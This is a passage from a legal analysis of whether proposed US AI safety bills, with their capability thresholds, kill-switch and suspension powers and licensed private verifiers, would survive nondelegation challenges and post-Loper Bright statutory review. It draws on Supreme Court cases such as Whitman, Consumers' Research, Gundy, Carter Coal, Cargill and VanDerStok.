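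The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed in 1999. It accepted that the EPA had considered sensible factors, including the severity of the harm, the number of people affected and the strength of the evidence. But those factors showed only that less pollution is safer than more. The court complained that the EPA's reasoning would let the agency choose any level between zero and just below the one that caused London's killer fog. The court wanted a "determinate criterion" for how much harm was too much, and told the EPA to find one in the statute.

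The Supreme Court reversed this ruling in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). Justice Scalia wrote that the Court had never demanded such a criterion. The drug law in *Touby*, for example, did not specify how imminent or serious a hazard had to be. The Court found it enough that "requisite" meant neither stricter nor looser than necessary.

Scalia also rejected the D.C. Circuit's remedy. If Congress has given away too much power, an agency cannot fix that by adopting its own limit, because choosing the limit would itself exercise the forbidden power. A careful rule from the Department of Commerce therefore could not supply a principle that Congress left out, though it could give developers the notice that a vague capability threshold lacks.

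Like the ozone at issue in *Whitman*, AI capability comes in degrees, and no test score cleanly separates safe models from dangerous ones. A developer who objected that Congress had not said how much help with a pathogen is too much would be repeating the argument that lost in that case.

### The claim that Congress must state a number

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the challengers argued that some statutes must contain a number to be constitutional. A 1996 law requires telecommunications carriers to pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, low-income people, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Carriers may pass the cost on to customers. The law requires contributions to be "sufficient" but sets no rate or maximum. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the contribution rate every quarter, and in early 2022 it was 25.2% of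 a carrier's interstate and international revenue.

Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, sued with a carrier and several consumers. They argued that the contributions were taxes and that Congress must put a numeric cap, a fixed rate or something equivalent in any law that lets an agency raise taxes.

Justice Kagan, writing for six justices, rejected this argument. The Court had twice refused to create a special delegation rule for taxes, and agencies such as the Federal Reserve Board already raise money under statutes that set no numeric limit. She also argued that a number is a poor measure of how tightly Congress controls an agency, since the challengers' rule would allow a law that let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion but forbid one that limited the agency strictly in words.

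Kagan then applied the ordinary test. She reasoned that "sufficient" sets a maximum as well as a minimum, because a friend asked to order sufficient food for five people has not followed instructions if he orders 500 pizzas. The statute also limits what the money is for by naming the beneficiaries and describing the services as essential, affordable and widely used.

The challengers objected that the statute calls universal service "an evolving level" of service, which the FCC redefines from time to time. Kagan saw this as a sensible response to changing technology. If Congress had defined universal service as a landline in every home, the program would have become obsolete. Defenders of an adjustable AI threshold could use the same argument, provided the purpose and criteria stay fixed.

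Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He argued that taxation is among the government's greatest powers and that the Court had never let an agency impose a domestic tax unless Congress had set the rate or at least a cap. The contribution rate had risen from under 4% in 1998 to nearly 37% in 2025 with no change in the statute, though he acknowledged that shrinking phone revenue explained part of the rise. He also accused the majority of rewriting the law. Under the statute, the FCC "shall consider" whether a service is essential and widely used, and Kagan treated these as conditions that every service must meet. The FCC itself had long held that it only had to consider them.

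Gorsuch's complaint matters for AI bills because they list many factors that an official must "consider". If courts treat these factors as binding limits, the bills are easier to defend, but they give agencies less freedom than the drafters may have expected.

Even under Gorsuch's dissent, Congress would not have to write a number into an AI safety law, because he demanded a rate or cap only for taxes. He accepted that regulatory fees are already limited by the costs they offset. That reasoning would cover the FRONTIER Act's registration fee, which must be "sufficient to offset the expenses" of running the registry.

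The majority declined to rule on two provisions that let the FCC fund "additional" and "advanced" services, because the challengers had made no separate argument about them. The Cato Institute's *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine* argues more generally that none of the Court's precedents would prevent it from striking down a law on nondelegation grounds in a future case. That is true, but the Court has not done so in ninety years.

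In a concurrence, Justice Kavanaugh defended the existing test. He thought broad delegations had become less worrying because courts have stopped deferring to agencies under *Chevron* and now require clear authorization for major rules. He added that the doctrine has an "even more limited role" in national security and foreign policy. He was concerned about delegations to independent agencies, whose heads the President cannot freely dismiss. The three House bills avoid this concern by giving power to the Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security, which the President controls.

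### Gorsuch's stricter test and who supports it

Gorsuch set out a stricter test in his dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). A 2006 law required sex offenders to register and let the Attorney General specify how the requirement applied to roughly half a million people convicted before the law passed. Herman Gundy was one of them, and he was convicted of failing to register. Four justices, led by Kagan, upheld the law by reading it to require the Attorney General to register earlier offenders as soon as feasible. Alito cast the fifth vote but did not join their opinion.

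Gorsuch, in a dissent that Chief Justice Roberts and Thomas joined, argued that the modern Court had turned "intelligible principle" into something far looser than Taft meant. Under his test, Congress must make the policy decisions when it regulates private conduct. It can then leave three kinds of work to others:

- filling in the details of a policy that Congress has chosen;
- finding the facts that bring a rule into effect;
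- handling matters that already fall partly within the power of the President or the courts, such as foreign affairs.

For a while this test seemed close to the five votes needed for a majority. The three dissenters in *Gundy* supported it. Alito wrote that he would support reconsidering the Court's approach if enough colleagues were willing. Kavanaugh, who had not taken part in *Gundy*, wrote later in 2019 that Gorsuch's analysis might deserve further consideration.

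*Consumers' Research* showed that support was weak, and the *Harvard Law Review* comment calls 2025 "another bad year for nondelegation". Roberts joined Kagan's opinion in full, Kavanaugh praised the existing test, and Justice Barrett joined the majority without writing separately. Gorsuch set aside his *Gundy* test because the challengers had not asked the Court to adopt it. He and Thomas are the firmest supporters of the stricter test. Alito is a likely third vote and Roberts a possible fourth, which is still one short of a majority.

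*Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), a larger case on presidential power, did not change this. The Court held that a 1977 emergency-powers statute did not authorize tariffs, so the majority did not need to decide whether Congress could have delegated the power to impose them. Thomas, dissenting, argued that the nondelegation doctrine covers only the power to make rules that take away life, liberty or property. He did not think tariffs do that, but fines on an American AI company would seem to.

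### The three bills under both tests

The bills give officials several different powers, with different amounts of guidance.

| Power | Guidance in the bill | Most useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Set "capability or other thresholds" (AI Incident Reporting Act) | Find models that could pose "significant risks", giving particular weight to a list of reportable activities | *Whitman* on the standard, *Gundy* on who is covered |
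| Redefine covered companies and systems every year (AI Kill Switch Act) | Three listed factors, plus any other the Secretary finds relevant | The $5 trillion example in *Consumers' Research* |
| License verifiers under the benefit-over-risk standard (FRONTIER Act) | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each | Laws that let agencies regulate in the "public interest" |
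| Suspend a model in an emergency (FRONTIER Act) | A finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | *Touby* |

The AI Incident Reporting Act's instruction to set capability thresholds should pass the current test comfortably. The bill has a clear policy of telling the government about models that could endanger national security or public safety. Its phrase "significant risks" is at least as informative as "requisite to protect the public health" in *Whitman*, and it describes several dangerous capabilities in some detail. The power is also narrower than the EPA's in *Whitman*, because the Secretary of Commerce would decide who must file reports, while air quality standards affect factories and drivers across the economy.

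The weakest part is the Secretary's power to add "any other capability, incident, or combination of circumstances" to the list of reportable activities. That list guides the choice of thresholds, so the Secretary could write some of the guidance that is supposed to limit the Secretary. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court approved a similar clause, which let the FCC add principles for universal service, because the additions had to be "consistent with" the rest of the statute. The AI bill has no such phrase, though additions must relate to "serious harm" to national security or public safety. A court could also confine them to dangers like those already listed.

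Gorsuch's test would be much harder to pass. Whether a model can automate the discovery of software flaws is a question of fact, but deciding how much of that ability makes a risk "significant" involves policy. The bill also closely resembles the law in *Gundy*, where Gorsuch objected that the Attorney General could decide which people the law bound. Under this bill, no developer is covered until the Secretary chooses a threshold. The government would reply that *Gundy* involved prison, while this bill imposes only civil penalties. It would also invoke national security, where the President has independent powers. The national security argument is weaker for "public safety", which the bill lists as a separate ground.

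Congress could strengthen the bill by choosing the policy itself. For example, it could cover any model that lets untrained people complete specified laboratory tasks about as often as trained people do, and leave Commerce to design the test and determine which models qualify. The agency would then mostly be finding facts and filling in details.

The AI Kill Switch Act starts with definite dollar figures, but its delegation is looser because it doesn't say what the Secretary of Homeland Security's yearly updates should achieve. The factors it lists are the burden on small businesses, the need to cover companies that could advance AI capabilities in national security, and the capabilities and deployment of the technology. These factors conflict, and the Secretary can add others. Kagan's point about the $5 trillion cap applies here too, because the dollar figures do little to limit a Secretary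 who can replace them.

The bill would probably still survive under the current test. A court could infer from the rest of the text that the definitions must be limited to systems for which a shutdown capability is worth its cost. It could also read "update" to permit adjustments but not an entirely new scheme. It could not treat the factors as mandatory conditions, as Kagan did with the FCC's, because a burden on small businesses is something to weigh and cannot be "met". Under Gorsuch's test, the yearly redefinition would probably fail.

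The shutdown power in the same bill is safer because it depends on a finding that a "covered incident" has occurred. Under Gorsuch's second category, Congress may make a rule depend on facts an official finds. A challenger could still argue that the most loosely defined kind of covered incident, a system pursuing an unintended goal, gives the official too much discretion.

The FRONTIER Act's standard requires benefits to exceed risk, a decision rule that the air quality law in *Whitman* lacked. The Court has also upheld laws that told agencies to regulate in the "public interest" or to set "just and reasonable" rates, after reading those phrases in light of the surrounding statute. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk by casualties and property damage, but it barely defines benefits, leaving open whether they include company profits, medical discoveries or military advantage.

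Gorsuch's test would threaten this provision most directly, because how much danger the public should accept in exchange for a useful technology is a basic policy question. In *Consumers' Research*, he compared the FCC's balancing of its many factors to asking "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Weighing better software against a small chance of mass death is at least as difficult. The government's best reply would be that the standard governs which verifiers get licenses and places no direct requirements on developers.

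The Under Secretary's power to raise the bill's compute and dollar thresholds is easier to defend, even under the stricter test. Congress chose the aim and the starting figures, which the official can only raise. An increase also frees developers from duties, so they would rarely have a reason to sue.

The emergency power closely resembles the one in *Touby*. "Imminent catastrophic risk" is narrower than "imminent hazard to the public safety", because the bill's definition sets minimums for casualties and damage. Orders also expire. A final order lasts 90 days, though the Secretary can renew it after a new finding. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, a final order must include a technical assessment that applies them. These limits should satisfy the current test even though a willful violation can lead to prison. The power's validity would be debatable under Gorsuch's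 test, because the Secretary finds facts about a particular model but also judges when a risk is serious enough to be "material".

A successful nondelegation argument is more likely to narrow one of these powers than to eliminate it. The plurality in *Benzene* narrowed the agency's power by requiring a finding of significant risk, and Kagan did so in *Consumers' Research* by reading factors as conditions. A developer might persuade a court that "significant risks" excludes remote possibilities, or that the Secretary needs test results before covering a model. Either ruling would help the developer but leave the statute in place.

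### When a private body holds the power

Courts are more suspicious when Congress gives public power to private parties. In the leading case, *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), a federal law let large coal producers, together with miners' representatives, set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of the industry. The Supreme Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the producers' interests often conflicted with those of the competitors they regulated.

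Congress responded with a law under which boards of coal companies only proposed prices, and a government agency could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld the law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). Since then, the main question has been whether the private body makes the decision or only advises the government.

A long dispute over Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, shows how much can depend on the power to refuse. A 2008 law told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to develop performance standards jointly, including standards for punctuality. Freight railroads, which own most of the track, could face an investigation and damages if they delayed passenger trains. If Amtrak and the agency disagreed, an arbitrator could settle the matter. The case went through four main rulings:

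1. In 2013, the D.C. Circuit struck down the arrangement because it considered Amtrak a private company.
2. In 2015, the Supreme Court held that Amtrak counts as part of the government for this purpose, since the government controls its board, most of its stock and its goals.
3. In 2016, the D.C. Circuit struck the arrangement down again. It held that letting a self-interested company regulate its competitors violated due process, and it also objected to how the arbitrator would be appointed.
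4. In 2018, the same court removed the arbitrator and upheld the rest, because the agency could now refuse anything Amtrak proposed.

A similar dispute arose over horseracing. In 2020 Congress put a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of national rules on doping and racetrack safety, under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC could not change the Authority's rules on policy grounds. Congress quickly gave the FTC that power, and in 2023 the Sixth Circuit upheld the amended law.

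The appeals courts then divided over enforcement. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the amended rulemaking system but objected that the Authority could investigate people, search their property and punish them, with FTC review only at the end. The Eighth Circuit disagreed two months later and refused to block the law. In June 2025, days after *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court sent both cases back to be reconsidered in light of that decision.

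*Consumers' Research* also addressed delegation to private parties. The FCC relies on a private nonprofit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, to project the fund's costs and add up carriers' revenue. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the figures. Kagan replied that the test is whether the recommendations take effect only with the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". The company also had to follow FCC rules and refer unsettled policy questions to the agency.

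The Fifth Circuit had struck down the FCC's program on a different theory, that a broad delegation to the agency and a handover to a private company could violate the Constitution in combination, even if each was lawful alone. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. Its ruling helps the FRONTIER Act, which combines a loose standard from Congress with private assessors who apply it, because a challenger must now show that one of the two arrangements is unlawful by itself.

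Justice Jackson doubted in her concurrence that the private nondelegation doctrine exists, because she found nothing in the Constitution's text to support a flat ban on delegating power to private parties. No other justice joined her opinion, so the FRONTIER Act's drafters should assume that the doctrine still applies.

### Licensed verifiers

As written, the FRONTIER Act's verification system should satisfy *Consumers' Research*. The Under Secretary must approve every element of an applicant's plan for assessing developers before granting a license, and the bill does not make a verifier's recommendations binding. If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, and only the Secretary can suspend the model. Verifiers can report violations, but only federal and state attorneys general can bring enforcement cases.

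A future regulation could upset this arrangement, because the bill calls for rules on when corrective action is mandatory. If the Under Secretary made every verifier's recommendation automatically binding, a private firm would decide what a developer must do, under a standard that leaves a lot of room for judgment. The horseracing and Amtrak cases suggest that the Under Secretary could solve this simply by approving, rejecting or changing each recommendation before it takes effect. After *Consumers' Research*, it wouldn't matter if the Under Secretary approved nearly all of them.

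Approving a verifier's methods in advance might not satisfy the nondelegation doctrine, because the government would control the tests but not the final judgment. Two verifiers using the same approved methods could disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks, whereas a formula for adding up phone revenue leaves little to decide.

The verifier's access to information is a more immediate concern. A developer must provide the records, staff and systems a verifier requests if they are reasonably necessary for the assessment, and refusing can bring a penalty of $1 million a day. A developer could compare this to the private investigations that troubled the Fifth Circuit in the horseracing case. But the verifier cannot impose the penalty, and the developer chooses which licensed verifier to hire. The Under Secretary can also order further assessments to check a verifier's findings.

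In *Carter Coal*, coal producers could set their rivals' wages. The bill largely avoids that conflict of interest by requiring verifiers to be independent of the AI industry. Verifiers still have interests of their own, though not those of a competitor. A verifier can lose its license for passing a model that turns out to fall short, but being too strict is not a listed ground for revocation. This might make verifiers overcautious, although they also depend on developers for business.

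The same principles would apply if Congress wrote a private organization's test into law. Congress sets the threshold itself if it adopts a specific version of the test and a passing score. If the law instead adopted the organization's future versions automatically, the organization could change developers' legal duties by editing the test questions. An agency would need to approve each new version, particularly if an AI company owned or funded the test.

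### Thresholds that developers write for themselves

Under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act, developers set thresholds for themselves. The federal doctrine on private delegation does not apply to the first two, which are state laws, and there is a good argument that the FRONTIER Act involves no delegation. The arrangement can look at first like an extreme private delegation because the regulated company writes part of its own rules.

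A developer that publishes a threshold binds only itself, whereas the producers in *Carter Coal* could bind competitors who had never agreed to their terms. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court described the private nondelegation doctrine as a bar on laws that allow "non-governmental entities to govern", and a company that makes commitments about its own products is not governing anyone else. It resembles a business that faces penalties for breaking a privacy policy it wrote itself.

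Congress also requires the company, by statute, to follow its framework, though the company chooses some of the content. The company can later revise the framework, but it must publish a justification for any material change within 30 days.

The nondelegation doctrine limits who may exercise government power, but it does not require Congress to exercise all the power it has. If Congress lets each company choose its own threshold, it has chosen not to regulate that decision, just as it does not regulate most business decisions. A critic could fairly object to this policy because, if companies can choose very different thresholds, Congress has not decided how much capability is too much.

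The argument becomes weaker if one developer's choices bind another. The FRONTIER Act tells the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks and requires each framework to cover how the developer incorporates "widely-accepted" industry approaches. Suppose the three largest developers agreed on a threshold for dangerous biological capability, and the Under Secretary required every framework to use whatever threshold those companies had at the time. A smaller rival would then have to follow rules written by its competitors, much as the smaller coal producers did. The Under Secretary could avoid this by studying the companies' threshold, deciding independently whether to adopt it and, if adopting it, issuing it as a government rule that the companies could not change.

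## Who decides what a capability term means after Loper Bright

Even when the Constitution lets Congress delegate a decision to an agency, a developer can argue that Congress did not do so, or that the agency misread the statute. Accepting either argument is a much smaller step for a judge than accepting a constitutional one, because the judge can set aside the agency's rule without questioning any act of Congress. Both arguments have also been easier to win since 2024.

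### From Chevron to Loper Bright

*Chevron* was about the phrase "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act, which required states to issue permits for building or modifying such sources of pollution. The EPA let states treat a whole plant as one source, so a company could add emissions from one machine without a permit if it cut them from another. The Supreme Court upheld this reading in two steps, which lower courts then applied for forty years. A judge first asked whether Congress had settled the precise question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading the agency offered, even one the judge thought was wrong or one that reversed the agency's earlier view.

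In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court ended courts' duty to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Herring fishermen had challenged a rule that made them pay up to $710 a day for the observers they had to carry. The fisheries statute did not address who should pay on herring boats, and two appeals courts had deferred to the agency. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". He reasoned that even an ambiguous statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacts it, and that courts must find that meaning themselves.

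The agency's view still counts as evidence. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), its weight depends on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is. Roberts added that a view may be especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time of enactment and has kept to it, and especially informative if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. So if Congress passed an AI law, an interpretation that the Department of Commerce published within months, with test results attached, would carry more weight than one it first offered in a lawsuit years later.

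It is unclear how much weight courts should give an agency's views after *Loper Bright*. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) lists this among the questions the decision left open. Mulvey and Pepson write for an advocacy group that welcomed the decision, and Mulvey was listed as counsel in the case, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the uncertainty.

### An order to define, an open word and silence

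A judge who reads a statute independently may conclude that Congress gave the choice to the agency, most clearly when Congress orders the agency to define a term. In one of the Supreme Court's examples, companies must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of a defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", and the statute requires the Commission to define that phrase by regulation. A court reviewing the definition would ask whether it stays within the power Congress gave and whether the Commission reasoned properly, not whether the judge would have chosen the same definition.

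The clause on capability thresholds in the AI Incident Reporting Act would work in much the same way. A developer could still argue that a threshold went beyond "significant risks", but it could not win just by offering a better definition.

Congress can also give an agency discretion by using a broad term. For example, the Clean Air Act tells the EPA to regulate power plants if it finds this "appropriate and necessary". In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the EPA had exceeded its discretion by deciding that regulation was "appropriate" without considering the cost. Under the FRONTIER Act, mitigation must be "adequate" to ensure that benefits outweigh catastrophic risk. This test probably gives the Under Secretary of Commerce similar discretion in licensing verifiers.

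If the statute merely leaves a question open, the court decides it. Roberts rejected *Chevron*'s assumption that a gap implicitly gives the agency power to fill it, because Congress may never have noticed the gap.

Most disputes will be over whether a term is an open word or an ordinary ambiguity. Law professor Mila Sohoni, in *Chevron's Legacy* (2025), notes that none of the statutes *Loper Bright* cited as delegations used "magic words", and that judges could therefore recognize delegations generously or sparingly. An agency might argue that "expert-level" is as open as "appropriate". But the open words in the Court's examples appear in sentences that instruct an agency to act, whereas "expert-level assistance" in a definition of catastrophic risk describes a model. Without a further instruction to the agency, a court would more likely treat the phrase as having one best meaning, even if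 that meaning is hard to find.

### Kagan's warning about AI

Justice Kagan, dissenting with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought many such phrases have no best meaning for a judge to find. She asked when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under the drug laws, and how different a population of squirrels must be to count as "distinct" under the Endangered Species Act. She also asked how many tourist flights over the Grand Canyon are consistent with a statute requiring "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" there. She argued these questions call for scientific knowledge, experience with the program or a choice between competing goals, and that Congress would normally want an agency to answer them.

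Justice Kagan, dissenting in Loper Bright, expected courts to take "a commanding role" in every field of regulation, and one of her examples was the question "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?"

Roberts replied that judges have always handled technical statutes, with help from the parties, outside experts and the agency itself. That is true, and a judge could learn enough microbiology to follow an argument about a laboratory test. But Kagan's objection was partly about policy, and knowing more microbiology would not tell a judge which experts Congress had in mind when it wrote "expert-level".

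*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* concludes that Kagan "probably somewhat overstates" the decision's importance for AI, because Congress can still tell an agency to define a term, as President Biden's executive order told Commerce to define the conditions for its reporting duty. This argument is good for future laws, since their drafters will know about *Loper Bright*, but it is weaker when drafters fail to foresee which of their words will become unclear. The Institute acknowledges that this is common with new technology.

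### A motor rule under the old test and the new one

The Institute's main example concerns electric motors. A 1992 statute required the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". It defined these as certain general-purpose motors built in a "two-digit frame number series" in accordance with a 1987 publication by the National Electrical Manufacturers Association, or NEMA. A frame number measures physical size. It is the distance in inches from the center of the shaft to the bottom of the motor's feet, multiplied by 16. The definition set no limit on power.

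In 2010 the Department of Energy set standards for motors from 0.25 to 3 horsepower. NEMA sued, arguing that its own publication listed ratings for small motors only up to 1 horsepower, and less for slower types. The Fourth Circuit ruled for the department, two to one, in *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. United States Department of Energy* (2011).

The majority thought the statute was ambiguous. It reasoned that the reference to NEMA's publication came after a comma and, read naturally, governed only the frame size, and that Congress could have specified a horsepower range, as it had for larger motors elsewhere in the same law. The court then found the department's reading reasonable, because manufacturers' catalogs advertised motors of up to 3 horsepower in small frames as general-purpose. Judge Shedd, dissenting, found that the statute clearly ruled out the department's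 reading. He thought the publication governed the whole definition, as both NEMA and the department had agreed during the rulemaking, and he cited a House report that described the motors as having "less than one horsepower".

The range of 0.25 to 3 horsepower comes from the efficiency standards, although the Institute describes the 2010 rule as a definition that specified it. The definition in the federal code (eCFR) still gives no horsepower figure. The department had set the limits of a statutory term without writing a new definition, and *Loper Bright* makes that kind of step riskier.

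The 2011 decision is fairly safe, because *Loper Bright* left in place earlier rulings that upheld particular agency actions. If the department issued the same rule for the first time today, it would need a different defense.

The department could first argue that Congress implicitly let it define the term by telling it to set standards and testing requirements. The Institute thinks this argument would probably be less likely to succeed than the *Chevron* argument was. If it failed, the judges would choose the better of the two readings. Most of the majority's points about the comma and the missing horsepower range would still help the department, because they are ordinary textual arguments. But the majority decided only that the statute did not rule out the department's reading, and it expressly declined to hold that this reading was the only permissible one.

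The department's own views would add little. It first considered the question publicly in 2006, fourteen years after Congress passed the law. In 2007 it published a document stating that NEMA's publication identified small motors as those of up to 1 horsepower. It also told commenters that the publication applied to "all facets" of the definition, but later argued in court that the key reference governed only the frame. The Fourth Circuit found these statements consistent with the rule, but a judge applying *Skidmore* could fairly see them as wavering. The catalogs are also less useful if the statute's meaning was fixed in 1992, unless they show how the trade used the words then. The department might still win, but its case would depend more on the comma than on its expertise.

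Both sides agreed that if the court had found the larger motors outside the definition, the whole rule would have had to be struck down, because the department had counted the energy savings from those motors when it justified the standards. An AI agency that justified a reporting rule by counting models it had no power to cover would run the same risk.

The publication's 1987 edition limited general-purpose motors to those with open housings, and a later edition added enclosed motors. The majority deliberately left the department free to argue in the future that it could regulate enclosed motors too, citing *Chevron*, which allowed agencies to change their minds. A court today would have to decide which edition Congress meant, and the agency could not then choose the other. If Congress wrote the 2026 edition of a biology benchmark into an AI law, Commerce could not switch to the 2029 edition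 just because the old questions had become too easy.

### A compute figure that nobody has the power to update

The Institute also imagines a federal statute with the May 2024 wording of California's SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model trained with enough compute to match a 10^26 model of 2024. In this hypothetical, Congress does not tell any agency to work out how much compute that takes in later years.

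Suppose Commerce finds in 2029 that developers can match the 2024 standard with a tenth of the compute, and issues a rule covering every model above 10^25 operations. A developer sues over a model that used 2 × 10^25 operations.

Commerce has a respectable textual argument. The clause's test is whether a "quantity of computing power" is "sufficiently large", which seems to call for a number, and the agency that enforces the law is the obvious body to calculate it. Under *Chevron* that would very likely have been enough. The developer would answer that Congress wrote one number and did not authorize anyone to write another. Commerce could point to the word "reasonably", which *Loper Bright* treats as a sign of flexibility. But in this clause the word describes what people could expect of a model, and does not instruct an agency.

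If the court found no delegation, it would have to interpret the clause itself. The performance standard would stay at the 2024 level, although more and more models would meet it. The judges would have to decide whether "benchmarks commonly used" means those of 2024 or those in use when the developer trains its model. They would also have to decide whether to assume an average developer's efficiency or this developer's own, and the difference could be large. Commerce's view would count only as far as it persuaded them.

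Once the court had settled those points, the 10^25 figure would be a factual estimate. It might be a very good one, and a court would take it seriously. But the developer could present evidence that its training methods were unusually inefficient and that nobody could have expected its model to match the 2024 standard. Developers just above 10^25 operations would then be arguing about their models' performance case by case, which a compute threshold is supposed to prevent.

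The Institute expects the outcome of such a case to depend on the statute's exact language, the rule and the judge's philosophy, and does not predict who would win. It adds that agencies may regulate more cautiously to avoid being sued, so some of the effect would never appear in a court decision. Even an explicit order to update the compute figure might be too narrow, because it might not let the agency consider anything except training compute. If developers found a way to make models much more capable after training, the figure could become a poor measure of capability even though Commerce had clear authority to update it.

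### How judges read technical definitions themselves

Two recent gun cases show how judges read technical definitions when they do not defer to an agency. *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), decided two weeks before *Loper Bright*, concerned bump stocks, which let a rifle slide back and forth so that the trigger repeatedly hits the shooter's finger. A rifle with one can fire hundreds of rounds a minute. Federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) had long treated most bump stocks as lawful but reversed its position after a gunman used them in the 2017 Las Vegas mass shooting.

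Justice Thomas, writing for six justices, examined the trigger mechanism with diagrams and concluded that each shot requires a separate function of the trigger, because the trigger has to reset before every shot. The device could produce nearly the same effect as a machine gun, but Congress had defined machine guns by their mechanism, not their rate of fire. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that this reading made the law easy to evade.

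*Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) involved a definition closer to a capability threshold. The Gun Control Act covers any weapon that will, is designed to, or "may readily be converted to" fire a projectile using an explosive. A 2022 ATF rule applied this definition to kits of parts for building a gun at home. Justice Gorsuch, writing for seven justices, upheld the rule against a facial challenge. He found that one popular kit was clearly covered because a person who had never seen it before had used it to build a working gun in 21 minutes with common tools. He did not set a time limit, and he left kits that are harder to assemble for later cases.

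President Biden's executive order covered a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" dangerous abilities. If Congress enacted those words, *VanDerStok* suggests that a court would enforce them even though they set no precise limit. They would cover a model that an ordinary programmer could make dangerous in an afternoon with a little extra training, but not one that needed a year's work by a specialist team. For the cases in between, an agency could list relevant factors, as ATF's rule did with time, tools, expertise and cost.

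The gun statute names starter guns, which fire blanks, as an example of a covered weapon. Turning one into a working firearm takes some effort, so Gorsuch could compare that effort with the work of assembling the kit. The executive order listed dangerous tasks but gave no example of an easy modification for a judge to use as a comparison. Ease is also harder to judge for a model than for a kit. Anyone can time the assembly of a kit, but a modification to a model that seems to need months of work may take an hour once someone publishes a method. A judge would have to decide whether "could be easily modified" refers to what people knew when the developer released the model or to what they learned later.

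*Cargill* matters more for the technical parts of the order's definition, such as its minimum of tens of billions of parameters. Those parts describe how a model is built, much as "a single function of the trigger" describes how a gun works. A model with the same dangerous abilities but only five billion parameters would fall outside the definition, and a court that followed *Cargill* would not extend the definition to cover it on the basis of those abilities. A drafter who adds technical details to make a capability threshold more certain also gives developers a way to avoid it.

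In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit interpreted the word "capability" in communications law, which defines an "information service" as the offering of "a capability" for acquiring, storing, retrieving or otherwise handling information. Internet providers that offer an information service are exempt from the heavier rules for telephone companies. Under *Chevron*, the D.C. Circuit had upheld the FCC's classification of internet access as a telecommunications service, and later upheld the agency's opposite classification. The Sixth Circuit read the definition without deferring to the FCC and struck down the agency's latest net neutrality rules. It held that providers offer the required capability because they let customers retrieve information, even though other companies store most of it.

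By the same reasoning, an AI model might have a "capability" if it lets a user do something dangerous with the help of another company's search engine or laboratory software. That reading would favor the government in a dispute over test conditions. But the Sixth Circuit was reading a definition that included a list of verbs, and "capability" could have a different best meaning in an AI statute that is worded differently.

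### Whether a model crosses the threshold

*Loper Bright* changed how courts review an agency's reading of the law, but not how they review findings of fact or policy choices that Congress left to the agency. The Administrative Procedure Act tells courts to overturn these findings and choices only if they are arbitrary or, in some formal proceedings, lack substantial evidence. Chief Justice Roberts treated this as support for his ruling, since the Act sets deferential standards for facts and policy but none for questions of law.

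The Supreme Court applied the distinction in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The Surface Transportation Board had approved a railroad to carry oil out of Utah after an environmental review of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit faulted the Board for not doing more to study the effects of extra drilling and refining elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that courts interpret statutes for themselves but should give substantial deference to an agency's technical and fact-dependent choices about what to study and in how much detail.

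The two kinds of review would apply to different parts of a dispute over a capability threshold. The table uses the earlier example of the model that scored 38% on a pathogen test under plain prompting and 71% with search and code tools. In this example, the developer is challenging an agency's decision that the model gives "expert-level assistance", under a statute that neither defines the phrase nor tells the agency to define it.

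| Question | Type | Who effectively decides |
|---|---|---|
| Does "expert-level" mean a typical specialist or a leading one? | Meaning of the statute | The court |
| Does the statute cover what a model can do with added tools? | Meaning of the statute | The court |
| Did the agency run the test competently, and did the model score 71%? | Fact | The agency, if its work was reasonable |
| Does 71% on this test amount to expert-level help? | Application of the words to the facts | Unsettled |

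The last question is likely to be the most important, and the justices disagreed about how to treat questions like it. In a 1944 case, the Supreme Court deferred to the National Labor Relations Board's decision that newsboys were "employees". Roberts said the Court had deferred because the question was closely tied to the facts, and added that it had been inconsistent even on such questions. Kagan replied that an agency defines a word by deciding whom it covers. She wrote that if courts still deferred on these questions, much of *Chevron* would survive, which she doubted the majority intended.

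A developer would use Kagan's description against the agency, arguing that if deciding that 71% is enough means deciding what "expert-level" means, then under *Loper Bright* the court should make that decision. The agency would answer that it had only evaluated a laboratory test, which is the kind of technical work that *Seven County* protects. The agency's position would be strongest if it had first published a general interpretation that a court could approve, such as "as accurate as the median practicing virologist", and had then measured both the virologists and the model. The final finding would then contain much less unstated interpretation.

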